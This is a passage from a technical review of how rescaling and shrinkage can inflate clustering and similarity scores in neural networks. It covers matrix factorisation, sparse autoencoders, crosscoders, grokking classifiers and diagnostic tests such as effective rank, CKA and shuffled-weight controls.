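Dividing out length can also produce numbers that have little to do with what the network learned. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films or products. It gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's rating of the item from the inner product of the two vectors.

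Suppose Ann has the vector (2, 1), Ben has (2, −1), and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The model predicts that Ann will rate the films 3 and 1, and that Ben will rate them 1 and 3. If we multiply the second coordinate of both films by any positive number t and divide the second coordinate of both users by t, every inner product stays the same, so the predictions do too. But the cosine similarity of the films becomes (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), which can take any value between −1 and 1.

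| t | Film vectors | Ann's vector | Ann's ratings | Cosine similarity of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3) | (2, 3) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The same model can therefore make the two films look unrelated, similar or opposite. The rescaling also changes the lengths (1.41, 1.05 or 3.16 for the first film), so length is no more meaningful than angle in this model.

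The penalty used in training determines whether this freedom remains. One common penalty preserves it by acting only on the product of the two learned matrices, which the rescaling leaves unchanged. Steck and colleagues prove that if such a model has as many dimensions as items, one of its equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. The other common penalty acts on the users' and items' vectors separately and gives unique cosine similarities. In the example, a weak penalty of this kind would make the films' similarity 1/3. These unique similarities may still not be meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones. They also cite evidence that models trained with the first penalty usually predict new ratings better.

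To see the effect on clusters, they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Different rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items belonged together. They expect similar problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models.

In a direct reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the problem comes from normalising after training. If the items must have length 1 during training, rescaling a coordinate usually breaks that constraint and so is ruled out. This is a good argument for the second view, but it only works with enough items with varied coordinates. It fails for the two films, which could have the unit vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with a similarity of 0.28, or (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with a similarity of −0.28. Ann's and Ben's vectors can adjust so that both versions predict the same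 ratings.

### Sparse autoencoders that could choose how much length to use

The strongest evidence against using length in the measure itself comes from language models. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal vectors from a few learned directions, called features, that it selects from a large dictionary. Normally a feature's score is its inner product with the vector x, so a long vector gets high scores from many features at once. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, replaced this score with

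e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w) + a constant for each feature

Here w is the feature's direction, and training adjusts a and b. When a = 0, length affects the score only through the shift to a common zero point, and when a = 1, the score is an inner product again.

On one layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, training gave a = 0.26 when all features shared one exponent. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. The new autoencoders rebuilt the vectors as well as the standard one. The researchers also measured how well the single best feature could predict a label, such as the language of a text. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 66.7 per cent with the standard autoencoder and about 81 per cent with the new ones. Most of the standard autoencoder's features had no counterpart in the new one, and 86 per cent of their activity was on the longest quarter of the vectors.

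This result depends on how the language model processes its vectors. Qwen3 divides each vector by its length before the next computation uses it, so the length has little direct effect. Swapping the directions of two vectors disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. In models with a different kind of normalisation, the advantage of the new score disappeared in deep layers.

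The learned exponents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a learned exponent can reflect its starting value more than the usefulness of length. In Naihin and Stambler's experiments, a started at zero and rose, although they describe training as driving it towards zero. In a deeper layer, the average exponent was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so it might have risen further. They did not test other starting values. In the search experiments, Feng and Watanabe also used training to set how much length to remove. Their exponents started at 0.5 and ended between 0.499 and 0.503, even though the fixed alternatives performed quite differently.

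The autoencoder also needed some information about vector length. In an early test with pure cosine scores and no adjustable scale, 97 per cent of the features stopped responding to any input, because the decoder could not rebuild vectors of the right length.

### Reporting length next to the energy

For a clustering energy, these results favour measuring direction and length separately. The squared distance between two points already contains both:

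‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos φ)

Suppose a clear photograph of a dog and a blurred one have representations that point the same way, with lengths 3 and 1. Their squared distance is 4, all of it due to length, and after normalisation it is 0. K-means on the raw vectors might separate the two photographs, while k-means on the normalised vectors would keep them together. The second grouping is better for sorting animals, but it ignores the difference in length, which may indicate that the network is less sure about the blurred one.

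A researcher could therefore compute the energy on normalised vectors and also report the average vector length in each cluster, divided by the average over the training data. A tight cluster of unusually short vectors might consist of unfamiliar inputs. This reading makes sense for networks trained on cosine similarity, where Draganov and colleagues found the link between length and familiarity, but not for a matrix factorisation whose penalty leaves the lengths undetermined.

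Naihin and Stambler tested a similar separation inside an autoencoder. In one variant, the features responded only to direction, and the decoder restored the original length at the end. This variant explained 76.7 per cent of the variance in the vectors, compared with 77.0 per cent for the standard autoencoder. Its best single features predicted labels with 78.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for the standard version.

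## Do optimisers take the shortcut in practice?

Which view is right depends partly on whether optimisers do change the scale when this lowers the loss. The null result in Deep k-Means doesn't settle the question, because shrinkage could not have shown up in its scores. Researchers have measured the effect more directly outside clustering, in sparse autoencoders, where smaller activations can lower the loss, and in classifiers, where larger outputs can.

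### The free rescaling in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside a language model and gives each of its features an activation fᵢ, which is zero or positive. Its decoder has a vector dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds x as

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b

where b is a constant vector. Only a few features should be active at a time. The number of active features has no useful gradient, so the usual loss contains the sum of the activations instead, which is an L1 penalty:

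‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Neuron-wise rescaling lowers this penalty without changing the reconstruction or which features are active. Dividing the encoder's weights and biases by a number a greater than 1 and multiplying the decoder vectors by a divides the penalty by a. With a = 10, activations of 3 and 1 become 0.3 and 0.1, and their sum drops from 4 to 0.4.

*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) describes this ambiguity and avoids it by giving every decoder vector length 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used the same constraint for language models in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Anthropic's interpretability team dropped the constraint in *Circuits Updates* (2024) and changed the penalty to λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. Dividing fᵢ by a and multiplying dᵢ by a leaves this product unchanged, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. The team considered this the most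 important change to its training method since its previous publication on the subject.

Researchers usually block this shortcut before training a sparse autoencoder, so these models provide little evidence of how much an optimiser would use it, though they do show clearly what happens to scale once it is blocked.

### Shrinkage that survives the repair

Suppose that a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and should contribute t to the reconstruction. Training then minimises

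(f − t)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = t − λ/2. For t = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9, with a loss of 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the correct activation of 1. Unlike rescaling, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged, this shrinkage makes it worse, so the squared error stops the activation from falling further. Weighting the penalty by decoder length doesn't prevent the shrinkage, because f‖d‖ is the size of the feature's contribution and the same calculation applies to it.

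The activation falls short of t by λ/2 however large t is, so weak features lose the largest share. With λ = 0.2, a feature that should contribute 0.2 contributes only 0.1, and one that should contribute 0.1 or less contributes nothing, so the shrinkage also changes which features are active.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured this shrinkage in the small language model Pythia-70m, using decoder vectors of length 1. The reconstructions were on average 84 to 89 per cent as long as the original vectors in the first five layers, and 99.5 per cent as long in the sixth. Wright and Sharkey then gave every feature its own scaling factor and trained only these factors, without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 6 per cent and undid 16 per cent of the damage to the model's predictions from replacing its vectors with the reconstructions. Weak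 features needed larger factors, as the formula predicts, but so did frequently active features, which it doesn't predict.

A ratio of lengths slightly exaggerates the problem, because an imperfect reconstruction should be a little shorter than the original even without a penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore used γ, the number by which to divide every reconstruction to get the smallest squared error. In the example with one feature, γ is 0.9. Standard sparse autoencoders had a γ below 1, and stronger penalties lowered it further. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports values of about 0.98 for a model trained on chess and 0.80 for one trained on Othello.

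### Designs that don't charge for size

Later designs avoid penalising the size of an activation. Gated sparse autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced, choose the active features in one step and estimate their strength in another, with a penalty only on the choice. Their γ was close to 1. JumpReLU autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) presented in *Jumping Ahead*, set activations below a learned threshold to zero, leave larger ones alone, and penalise the number of active features directly. Top-k autoencoders simply keep the k largest activations and need no penalty. (The cosine scores of Naihin and Stambler deal with the length of the input vector, which is a separate matter.)

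It is less clear how much of the L1 penalty's harm came from scale. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) held the decoder fixed and searched for activations that gave better reconstructions. The search raised the activations on average in L1 autoencoders but not in top-k ones, as one would expect if the L1 penalty had shrunk them. But it closed only part of the gap between the two designs. Rescaling and shifting the activations of a trained L1 autoencoder also removed the shrinkage, but accounted for only a small part of the gated design's advantage.

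Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a larger effect in a toy model that represented 32 known features in eight dimensions. Refitting the activations raised them by 22.5 per cent in the L1 autoencoder and closed 91 per cent of its reconstruction gap. In the top-k autoencoder, it lowered them by only 0.05 per cent. The toy result suggests that scale can account for nearly all the damage when the features are simple. In language models, the L1 penalty also seems to lead to worse feature directions, which rescaling can't repair.

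Researchers have largely acted on these findings. In a replication published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic found a significant benefit from gated and top-k autoencoders. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) later described a new setup with learned thresholds on the same site. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses a top-k autoencoder to avoid shrinkage. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still treats shrinkage as one of the main difficulties of training with an L1 penalty.

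### Shared features that looked specific to one model

Shrinkage can also lead to a wrong conclusion about structure. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. Here the models were Gemma 2 2B and the version of it that Google had trained further for conversation. Each feature has one activation f but two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model. The penalty for a feature is

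λf(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This penalty is weighted by decoder length, so rescaling alone does not lower it. Earlier researchers had assumed that a feature was new in the chat model if the length of its base vector was near zero.

The formula f = t − λ/2 shows why this can fail. Suppose a feature should contribute 0.2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is again 0.2. Each contribution shrinks separately by 0.1, leaving 0.1 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model, even though the base model has it at half strength.

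Minder and colleagues tested for this by taking the chat vector of each supposedly new feature and measuring how well a rescaled copy of it explained the base model's activations. If the penalty had removed a real base contribution, that contribution should still be present in the base model's reconstruction error. They found such traces for many features. They also found a fault unrelated to scale. The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate features, one for each model, so training doesn't favour the shared one. Together, these faults affected most of the 3,176 features that had looked specific to the chat model.

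A crosscoder with a top-k rule largely avoided both faults. To test whether this mattered, the researchers added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured the gap between its predictions and the real chat model's. With the top-k crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific by vector length closed 50 per cent of the gap at the start of a response, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more chat-specific did no better than the other. Yet when the researchers added all the features, the two crosscoders closed almost exactly the same share of the gap. The L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models but made it hard to tell which features were responsible. These experiments used the middle layers of small models.

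### Classifiers that raise their outputs

A classifier gives every class a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes, this is

log(1 + e^(−m))

where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other score. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127. Doubling both scores doubles the margin to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.018, although the answer is the same. For a wrong answer, doubling makes things worse. A margin of −2 costs 2.127, and a margin of −4 costs 4.018. So once a network labels all its training examples correctly, it can always lower the loss by multiplying its outputs by a larger constant. Before that point, larger outputs also increase the cost of its mistakes.

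Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, measured how much of training goes into this shortcut. They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right. One of their tasks was addition modulo 113, with 40 per cent of all pairs of numbers used for training and the rest for testing. They trained small networks without weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

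They call a change to the weights "naïve loss minimisation" if it multiplies all the outputs by the same constant above 1 and lowers the loss. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 has this effect once the network classifies every training example correctly. In networks with biases, scaling up the last layer has the same effect. After the networks had memorised their training examples, the updates quickly aligned with this rescaling direction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.9, which means that rescaling made up about 81 per cent of an update's squared length. This is the clearest evidence that an optimiser's updates can consist mostly of rescaling.

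### When the numbers run out

The growth eventually causes a numerical failure. The softmax divides by 1 + e^(−m), where m is the margin, but 32-bit numbers keep only about seven significant digits. When m passes about 16.6, the sum rounds to exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct class's score become exactly zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that this happens at a margin of about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16.

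In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, generalisation stopped when this failure began, and it stopped earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. When they deliberately removed the correct class's gradient from a network that was still improving, the effect was much the same. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, and networks that had been stuck at chance learned the task without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially.

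Barron and colleagues reached a similar result by correcting the arithmetic and leaving the loss unchanged. On a task with sums of squares modulo 97, also without weight decay, test accuracy with the standard code fell from 61 to 23 per cent when the margin reached the 32-bit limit. With the corrected code, accuracy rose to 85 per cent while the margin kept growing. So a network can take the shortcut and still learn the structure of the task, as long as the arithmetic stays accurate.

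Rescaling does seem to delay learning, though. To test this, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights θ:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (⟨θ, ∇L⟩/‖θ‖²) θ

The remaining gradient, ∇⊥L, is perpendicular to θ. A small step against it still lowers the loss, because its inner product with the full gradient is ‖∇⊥L‖², which is positive unless the full gradient points purely along θ. With this method, a small transformer reached 100 per cent test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without the long phase of memorisation. On addition, the method was also faster than the best weight decay setting.

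The benefit mostly disappeared on standard datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, accuracy is how often the model's top five guesses included the correct next token.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 87.2 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| Linear replacement for the exponential | 87.0 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 51.9 |
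| Projected gradient | 87.2 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 59.6 |

Only the projected gradient on CIFAR-100 gave a clear improvement. The ordinary runs already used weight decay, and the language model made only one pass over its training text, so it had little chance to memorise it. Barron and colleagues also note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### Conditions that favour the shortcut

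To take the shortcut, the optimiser needs a change of scale that lowers the loss without making anything else worse. With cross-entropy, scaling up the outputs does this once the training examples are classified correctly. With squared error, the outputs would overshoot their targets, which may be why some shallow networks grok with squared error and no weight decay. In a repaired sparse autoencoder, shrinking the activations worsens the reconstruction, so they shrink by only a limited amount. A k-means term with a decoder is more like cross-entropy, since the decoder can compensate for any change of scale.

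An opposing term such as weight decay can turn endless drift in scale into a fixed bias. Barron and colleagues calculated where weight decay stops the margin from growing under AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its size plus a small constant ε. This division keeps the steps large as the gradients shrink, until the gradients are about as small as ε. The margin should therefore settle near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 27.6 for ε = 10⁻¹². The measured margins were 17.9 and 27.4. Without weight decay, margins rose past the predicted values. Even with weight decay, the final scale depended on ε, an optimiser setting, and not on anything in the task.

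An optimiser can keep moving along a free direction indefinitely, so how far it gets depends on training time. Under plain gradient descent, the slope of cross-entropy shrinks with the margin m roughly as e^(−m). If only the scale of the last layer changes, reaching a margin of 10 therefore takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5. AdamW reaches a margin of 10 much sooner than plain gradient descent.

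A similar calculation applies to deep clustering. Take the loss R + λC from the first view, where R is the reconstruction error and C the k-means energy. Let S be the sum of squares of the encoder's last-layer weights and biases and the cluster centres, and B the sum of squared weights in the decoder's first layer. Because R doesn't change when the encoder shrinks and the decoder expands to match, its effects on S and B cancel in the difference. By Euler's theorem, very small gradient steps then change S − B at the rate

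−4λC

The encoder side therefore keeps shrinking relative to the decoder as long as the clustering energy is positive. With λ = 0.1, C near 1 and a step size of 0.001, the difference falls by about 0.4 every 1,000 steps. The drift slows as C falls, whether through shrinkage or real clustering.

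## How to tell shrinkage from real clustering

A clustering energy can fall during training without the points forming tighter groups, because the optimiser can keep changing the scale if nothing constrains it. Six tests help to distinguish this change of scale from real clustering. The check for collapse comes first because several of the other measurements are uninformative once the points have nearly merged.

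### Check for collapse

Nearest neighbours, cluster counts and most comparisons between representations depend on the differences between points. If the points coincide except for rounding errors, these measures reflect the rounding errors. A simple check is to divide every vector by its length, take the mean m of the results and compute 1 − ‖m‖². This number is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and 1 when the normalized vectors average to zero.

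The experimenters behind *Part 1* use the effective rank instead, which Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, introduced for signal processing. Put the tokens in the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares pₖ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

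The result is 1 if all tokens lie on one line through the origin, and d if they extend equally in d directions. Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying the whole matrix by a non-zero constant doesn't change it, and neither does rotating the space or reordering the tokens. Changing the length of a single token does, as two perpendicular tokens show:

| Lengths of the two tokens | Effective rank |
|---|---|
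| 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.36 |
| 100 and 1 | 1.06 |

Some users describe this loosely. A comment in the code for *Part 1* suggests that the effective rank of the raw vectors captures scale as well as directional collapse. A common factor has no effect on it, however, and the raw version is sensitive only to differences in length between tokens. (*Part 1* also reports a version for normalised tokens, which depends on direction alone.)

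Token lengths can differ greatly in language models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured jumps in the first token's length by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They prove that the square of the largest singular value is at least the squared length of that token. If one token out of 500 is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, a single direction holds at least 99.95 per cent of the total squared length, wherever the other 499 tokens point. When they removed one layer's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, its length stayed within a factor of two of the others, and an entropy closely related to effective rank stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces a similar loss of dimensions to one layer, where the first token's length suddenly grows.

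*Part 1* discards some measurements when the raw effective rank falls below 2. This rule can give a false alarm when one token is very long. It also fails for two tight clusters at opposite poles, which have an effective rank of 1 because they lie on one line. For these clusters, 1 − ‖m‖² is 1, so the two checks work better together.

Effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, computes one version from the raw vectors. For another, it centres the vectors, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and squares the singular values before computing their shares. Squaring alone would lower the effective rank for singular values of 10 and 1 from 1.36 to 1.06.

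### Rescale and measure again

The next test is to multiply all the representations and cluster centres by 0.5 and by 2 and compute the measure again. This changes the k-means energy but not the silhouette coefficient. For a measure on the weights of a ReLU network, one can draw a random positive constant for each hidden neuron, apply the neuron-wise rescaling, confirm that the outputs haven't changed and recompute the measure. This would show that rescaling alone can change the share of squared weight inside clusters, which rose from 0.67 to 0.99 in the small example network.

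The test should use the actual code, because implementation details can break an invariance that holds in the formula. The effective-rank code in *Part 1* drops singular values below 10⁻¹⁰ before it computes the shares, so extreme shrinkage would change the result. *LAYERSCOPE* avoids this problem by adding a small constant to the shares after dividing by the sum.

If rescaling changes the measure, a change of scale could explain the fall in energy, but this doesn't prove that training changed the scale. If the measure stays the same, this rules out only the rescalings that were tried.

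### Log the norms next to the energy

Logging the scale throughout training shows whether it changed. Useful quantities to log are the root-mean-square distance of the representations from their mean, the median and largest vector lengths, the norm of each weight matrix, the lengths of the centres, and any learned temperature. The average length could hide a single very long token. If the network normalises its vectors, any learned matrix between that step and the energy should be logged separately, because its size can act as a temperature.

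For the k-means energy J, these logs are enough to calculate how much of a fall comes from scale. Let r be the root-mean-square norm of the n points, measured from their common mean, and let Q = J/(nr²), which is the ratio of within-group to total spread. Then

log J = 2 log r + log Q + log n

Suppose that the energy falls by 80 per cent while r halves:

| Quantity | Multiplied by | Change in logarithm | Share of the fall |
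|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, J | 0.20 | −1.609 | 100% |
| Scale, r² | 0.25 | −1.386 | 86% |
| Scale-free ratio, Q | 0.80 | −0.223 | 14% |

The groups tightened by 20 per cent relative to the overall spread, not by 80 per cent. The calculation uses logarithms because successive percentage falls can't simply be added. A fall of 75 per cent followed by one of 20 per cent makes a total fall of 80 per cent, not 95.

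A shrinking scale can also lower the energy even as the clustering gets worse. Halving r alone would cut the energy to a quarter, so if the energy only halves, Q must have doubled.

Measuring r from the origin would give wrong answers when the whole cloud moves. If all points and centres shift towards the origin by the same amount and in the same direction, the vectors get shorter but the energy and the grouping stay the same.

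The calculation is exact only for homogeneous energies. For the interaction energy, the share of the fall due to scale depends on whether we shrink or separate the tokens first, so it should be reported as a range. For example, suppose two tokens start at the same position with length 1 and end up pointing in opposite directions with length 0.5. With β = 1, the average of the exponentials falls from 2.718 to 1.031. Scale accounts for 77 per cent of the fall in the logarithm if we shrink the tokens first, but 42 per cent if we separate them first.

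None of this identifies the cause of the shrinkage. Weight decay, for example, could shrink the representation even if the energy had no influence on it.

### Split the gradient and the update

The gradient shows more directly whether shrinking lowers the energy. The projection that Prieto and colleagues used splits the gradient into a part along the current vector, which changes the vector's length, and a perpendicular part, which turns it. The radial share, the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies along the vector, is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. This share was 0.7 per cent when the four points on a line and their centres could move freely, and 100 per cent when a single weight controlled all the points.

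For a measure that ignores scale, the radial share should be zero, so computing it also checks the code. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) shows that the gradient of any scale-invariant loss, such as one based on cosine similarity, gets smaller as the weights grow. This makes gradients from different stages of training hard to compare. The angle through which each step turns the weights is a better basis for comparison.

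The split should use the gradient of the energy term alone and treat each layer separately. In an autoencoder, the free rescaling shrinks the encoder's last layer W and enlarges the decoder's first layer V. If W and V have the same norm, the direction of this change is perpendicular to the combined weight vector. Splitting the combined vector would then show no radial part, while splitting by layer would show both changes.

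However, optimisers rarely follow the raw gradient. Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one. Each was perpendicular to the weights when it was computed, but the weights have turned since then, so its contribution to the update now points slightly outwards. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) shows that the radial part of the update is generally non-zero with momentum or AdamW, even if the loss is exactly scale-invariant. The gradient is therefore enough to check whether changing the scale would lower the loss, but the update is needed to tell how the norm changes.

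Write one update as w′ = (1 − γ)w − ηu, where u is the optimiser's direction, η the step size and γ the fraction that weight decay removes. The squared norm then changes by

−(2γ − γ²)‖w‖² − 2η(1 − γ)⟨w, u⟩ + η²‖u‖²

These terms are the effects of weight decay, the radial part of the update and the length of the step. Suppose that w has length 1, the step ηu has length 0.01, the cosine between w and u is −0.1, and γ is 0.001. The terms are then about −0.0020, +0.0020 and +0.0001, so the norm hardly changes. Weight decay alone would halve it in roughly 700 steps. A flat curve of logged norms can therefore result from two strong effects that cancel out.

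The radial share of the update in this example is only 1 per cent, so a small share doesn't mean a small effect over time. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, measured the cosine during training with two variants of the optimiser Muon. After an early phase, it stayed negative and changed slowly. The radial part had little direct effect on how far each step turned the weights, but they don't rule out a longer-term effect through the norm.

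### Follow a measure that training doesn't use

A scale-invariant measure outside the loss gives independent evidence, because training doesn't directly optimise it. The ratio Q and the silhouette coefficient work well for groups of points. Effective rank measures roughly how many directions a representation uses, but a higher value isn't always better. *RankMe* (2022) uses it to predict how well a representation will work on other tasks, and recommends it only for comparing runs of the same method.

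Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two representations of the same inputs are, for example those of one layer before and after training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put the representations in the rows of two matrices X and Y and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

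where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables, each of which lists the inner products of all pairs of inputs in one representation. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tables are proportional.

CKA doesn't change if someone shifts, rotates or reflects either representation, or multiplies it by a non-zero constant. Stretching a single coordinate does change it. CKA between the four corners of a square and those of a copy three times as large is 1, but if the copy is three times as wide and the same height, CKA is 0.78. Unequal changes in token length also affect it, as do duplicated coordinates, which *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists among its sensitivities. A version with Gaussian similarities is unaffected by scale only if the bandwidth adapts to the data. Kornblith and colleagues set the bandwidth to a fraction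 of the median distance between examples.

The four points on a line show how CKA and Q complement each other:

| Change to the four points | Q | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Everything halved | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Groups tightened | 0.0025 | 0.998 |
| Second and third points swap places | 0.0099 | 0.04 |

Halving the scale changes neither Q nor CKA. Making the groups twice as tight cuts Q to a quarter but barely affects CKA, because the large distance between the groups dominates the inner products. A CKA close to 1 therefore doesn't rule out real clustering. When two points swap groups, Q stays the same because the clusters are as tight as before, but CKA drops almost to zero.

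*Part 1* adds a third measure, the fraction of tokens that keep the same nearest neighbour from one layer to the next. It is meant to detect pairs that exchange partners while CKA hardly changes. The table shows that CKA changes when the exchange is between distant groups, so the third measure helps mainly when the tokens involved are close together compared with the rest of the cloud.

CKA is another reason to check for collapse first. If all the points in one representation coincide, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) assumes that both centred matrices are non-zero. If the points almost coincide, CKA compares rounding errors and can still give a high score. Even without a collapse, short texts can produce a high CKA between unrelated representations. For n tokens with d coordinates each, two independent clouds of Gaussian noise have a CKA of about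 d/(d + n), which is 0.97 for 23 tokens and 768 coordinates. The number of tokens should therefore be well above the number of coordinates. Researchers can also manipulate CKA without changing what a network does.

### Compare with random and shuffled weights

A trained network may score well on a clustering measure just because its weights have a certain size. One test is to replace the weights with random ones of the same size. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They drew each new weight matrix from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. For comparison, they also used the models' actual weights from before training.

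Heap and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on all versions. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could explain the features. In larger models, the size-matched weights gave results closer to the trained model than the initial weights did. They suspect this is because training changes the weight norms. If so, a comparison with the initial weights mixes the effect of size with the effect of learning. One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in random models stayed simple.

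Two matrices with the same Frobenius norm can still differ in other ways. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has the same norm as one with a single nonzero singular value of 2, but the second can stretch a vector twice as far. The effective temperature of attention can also differ, as in the comparison of trained and random ALBERT.

For measures on the weights, the shuffled copies that Filan and colleagues used are a stricter control, because shuffling keeps every weight in a layer and changes only the positions. Filan and colleagues also report how many standard deviations the trained network's n-cut lies from the mean of its shuffled copies. Going by their averages, the n-cut of the unpruned networks they trained for a low n-cut was about 3.4 standard deviations above that mean, so these networks were less clustered than their shuffled copies. The number of copies limits the strength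 of the evidence, since with 50 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

In a pruned network, an ordinary shuffle also moves the zeros and so changes which neurons are connected. An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), therefore added a control that shuffles only the non-zero weights. Before pruning, the two controls give nearly the same results because almost no weights are exactly zero. Neither control corrects for neuron-wise rescaling, so each neuron's incoming weights should be scaled to a standard length before the shuffle.

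### What a pass would establish

A network passes every test if its points haven't collapsed, Q accounts for most of the fall in energy, the energy's gradient is mostly perpendicular to the current vectors, an invariant measure outside the loss has improved, and the network does better than its random and shuffled controls. Passing them all would be strong evidence, at least for the sampled inputs, that the arrangement changed and that a uniform change of scale doesn't explain the fall in energy.

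Even if the clusters pass every test of scale, the energy term may not have caused the change, because the rest of the loss might have produced the same groups. Checking this requires a second training run without the energy term. The groups may also be meaningless. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, DEC formed four well-separated clusters with arbitrary members, and such clusters could pass every test of scale. Only a comparison with labels or with the network's behaviour can detect that failure.

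A failed test doesn't prove that no clustering took place. In the worked example, scale explains 86 per cent of the fall in energy, but the groups still became 20 per cent tighter by the scale-free ratio.

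## What can still go wrong once scale is removed

Shrinking the points does not improve a measure that ignores scale, but an optimiser can still improve the clustering score in other useless ways. Researchers who trained networks on scale-free measures, or normalised the representations first, ran into several of these. Each of their fixes removed a particular set of trivial solutions and left the rest available.

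### The silhouette and undecided points

The silhouette coefficient can serve as a training objective as well as a check. For a point i, let aᵢ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Then take its average distance to the members of each other cluster, and let bᵢ be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette of the point is

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

and the score of a whole clustering is the mean over all points. Halving every coordinate halves both aᵢ and bᵢ, so the score doesn't change. The four points on a line score 0.900 before and after halving, and 0.950 when the groups are twice as tight.

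Gradient descent can't train on the silhouette score directly, because a point's membership jumps from one cluster to another. *Deep Clustering Using the Soft Silhouette Score* (Vardakas, Papakostas and Likas, 2024) lets each point belong partly to every cluster. A small network gives each point a probability for each of K clusters, and these probabilities weight the average distances. The method then computes a silhouette value for each cluster, as if the point belonged there, and averages these values using the point's probabilities as weights. The loss is 1 minus the score, plus an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

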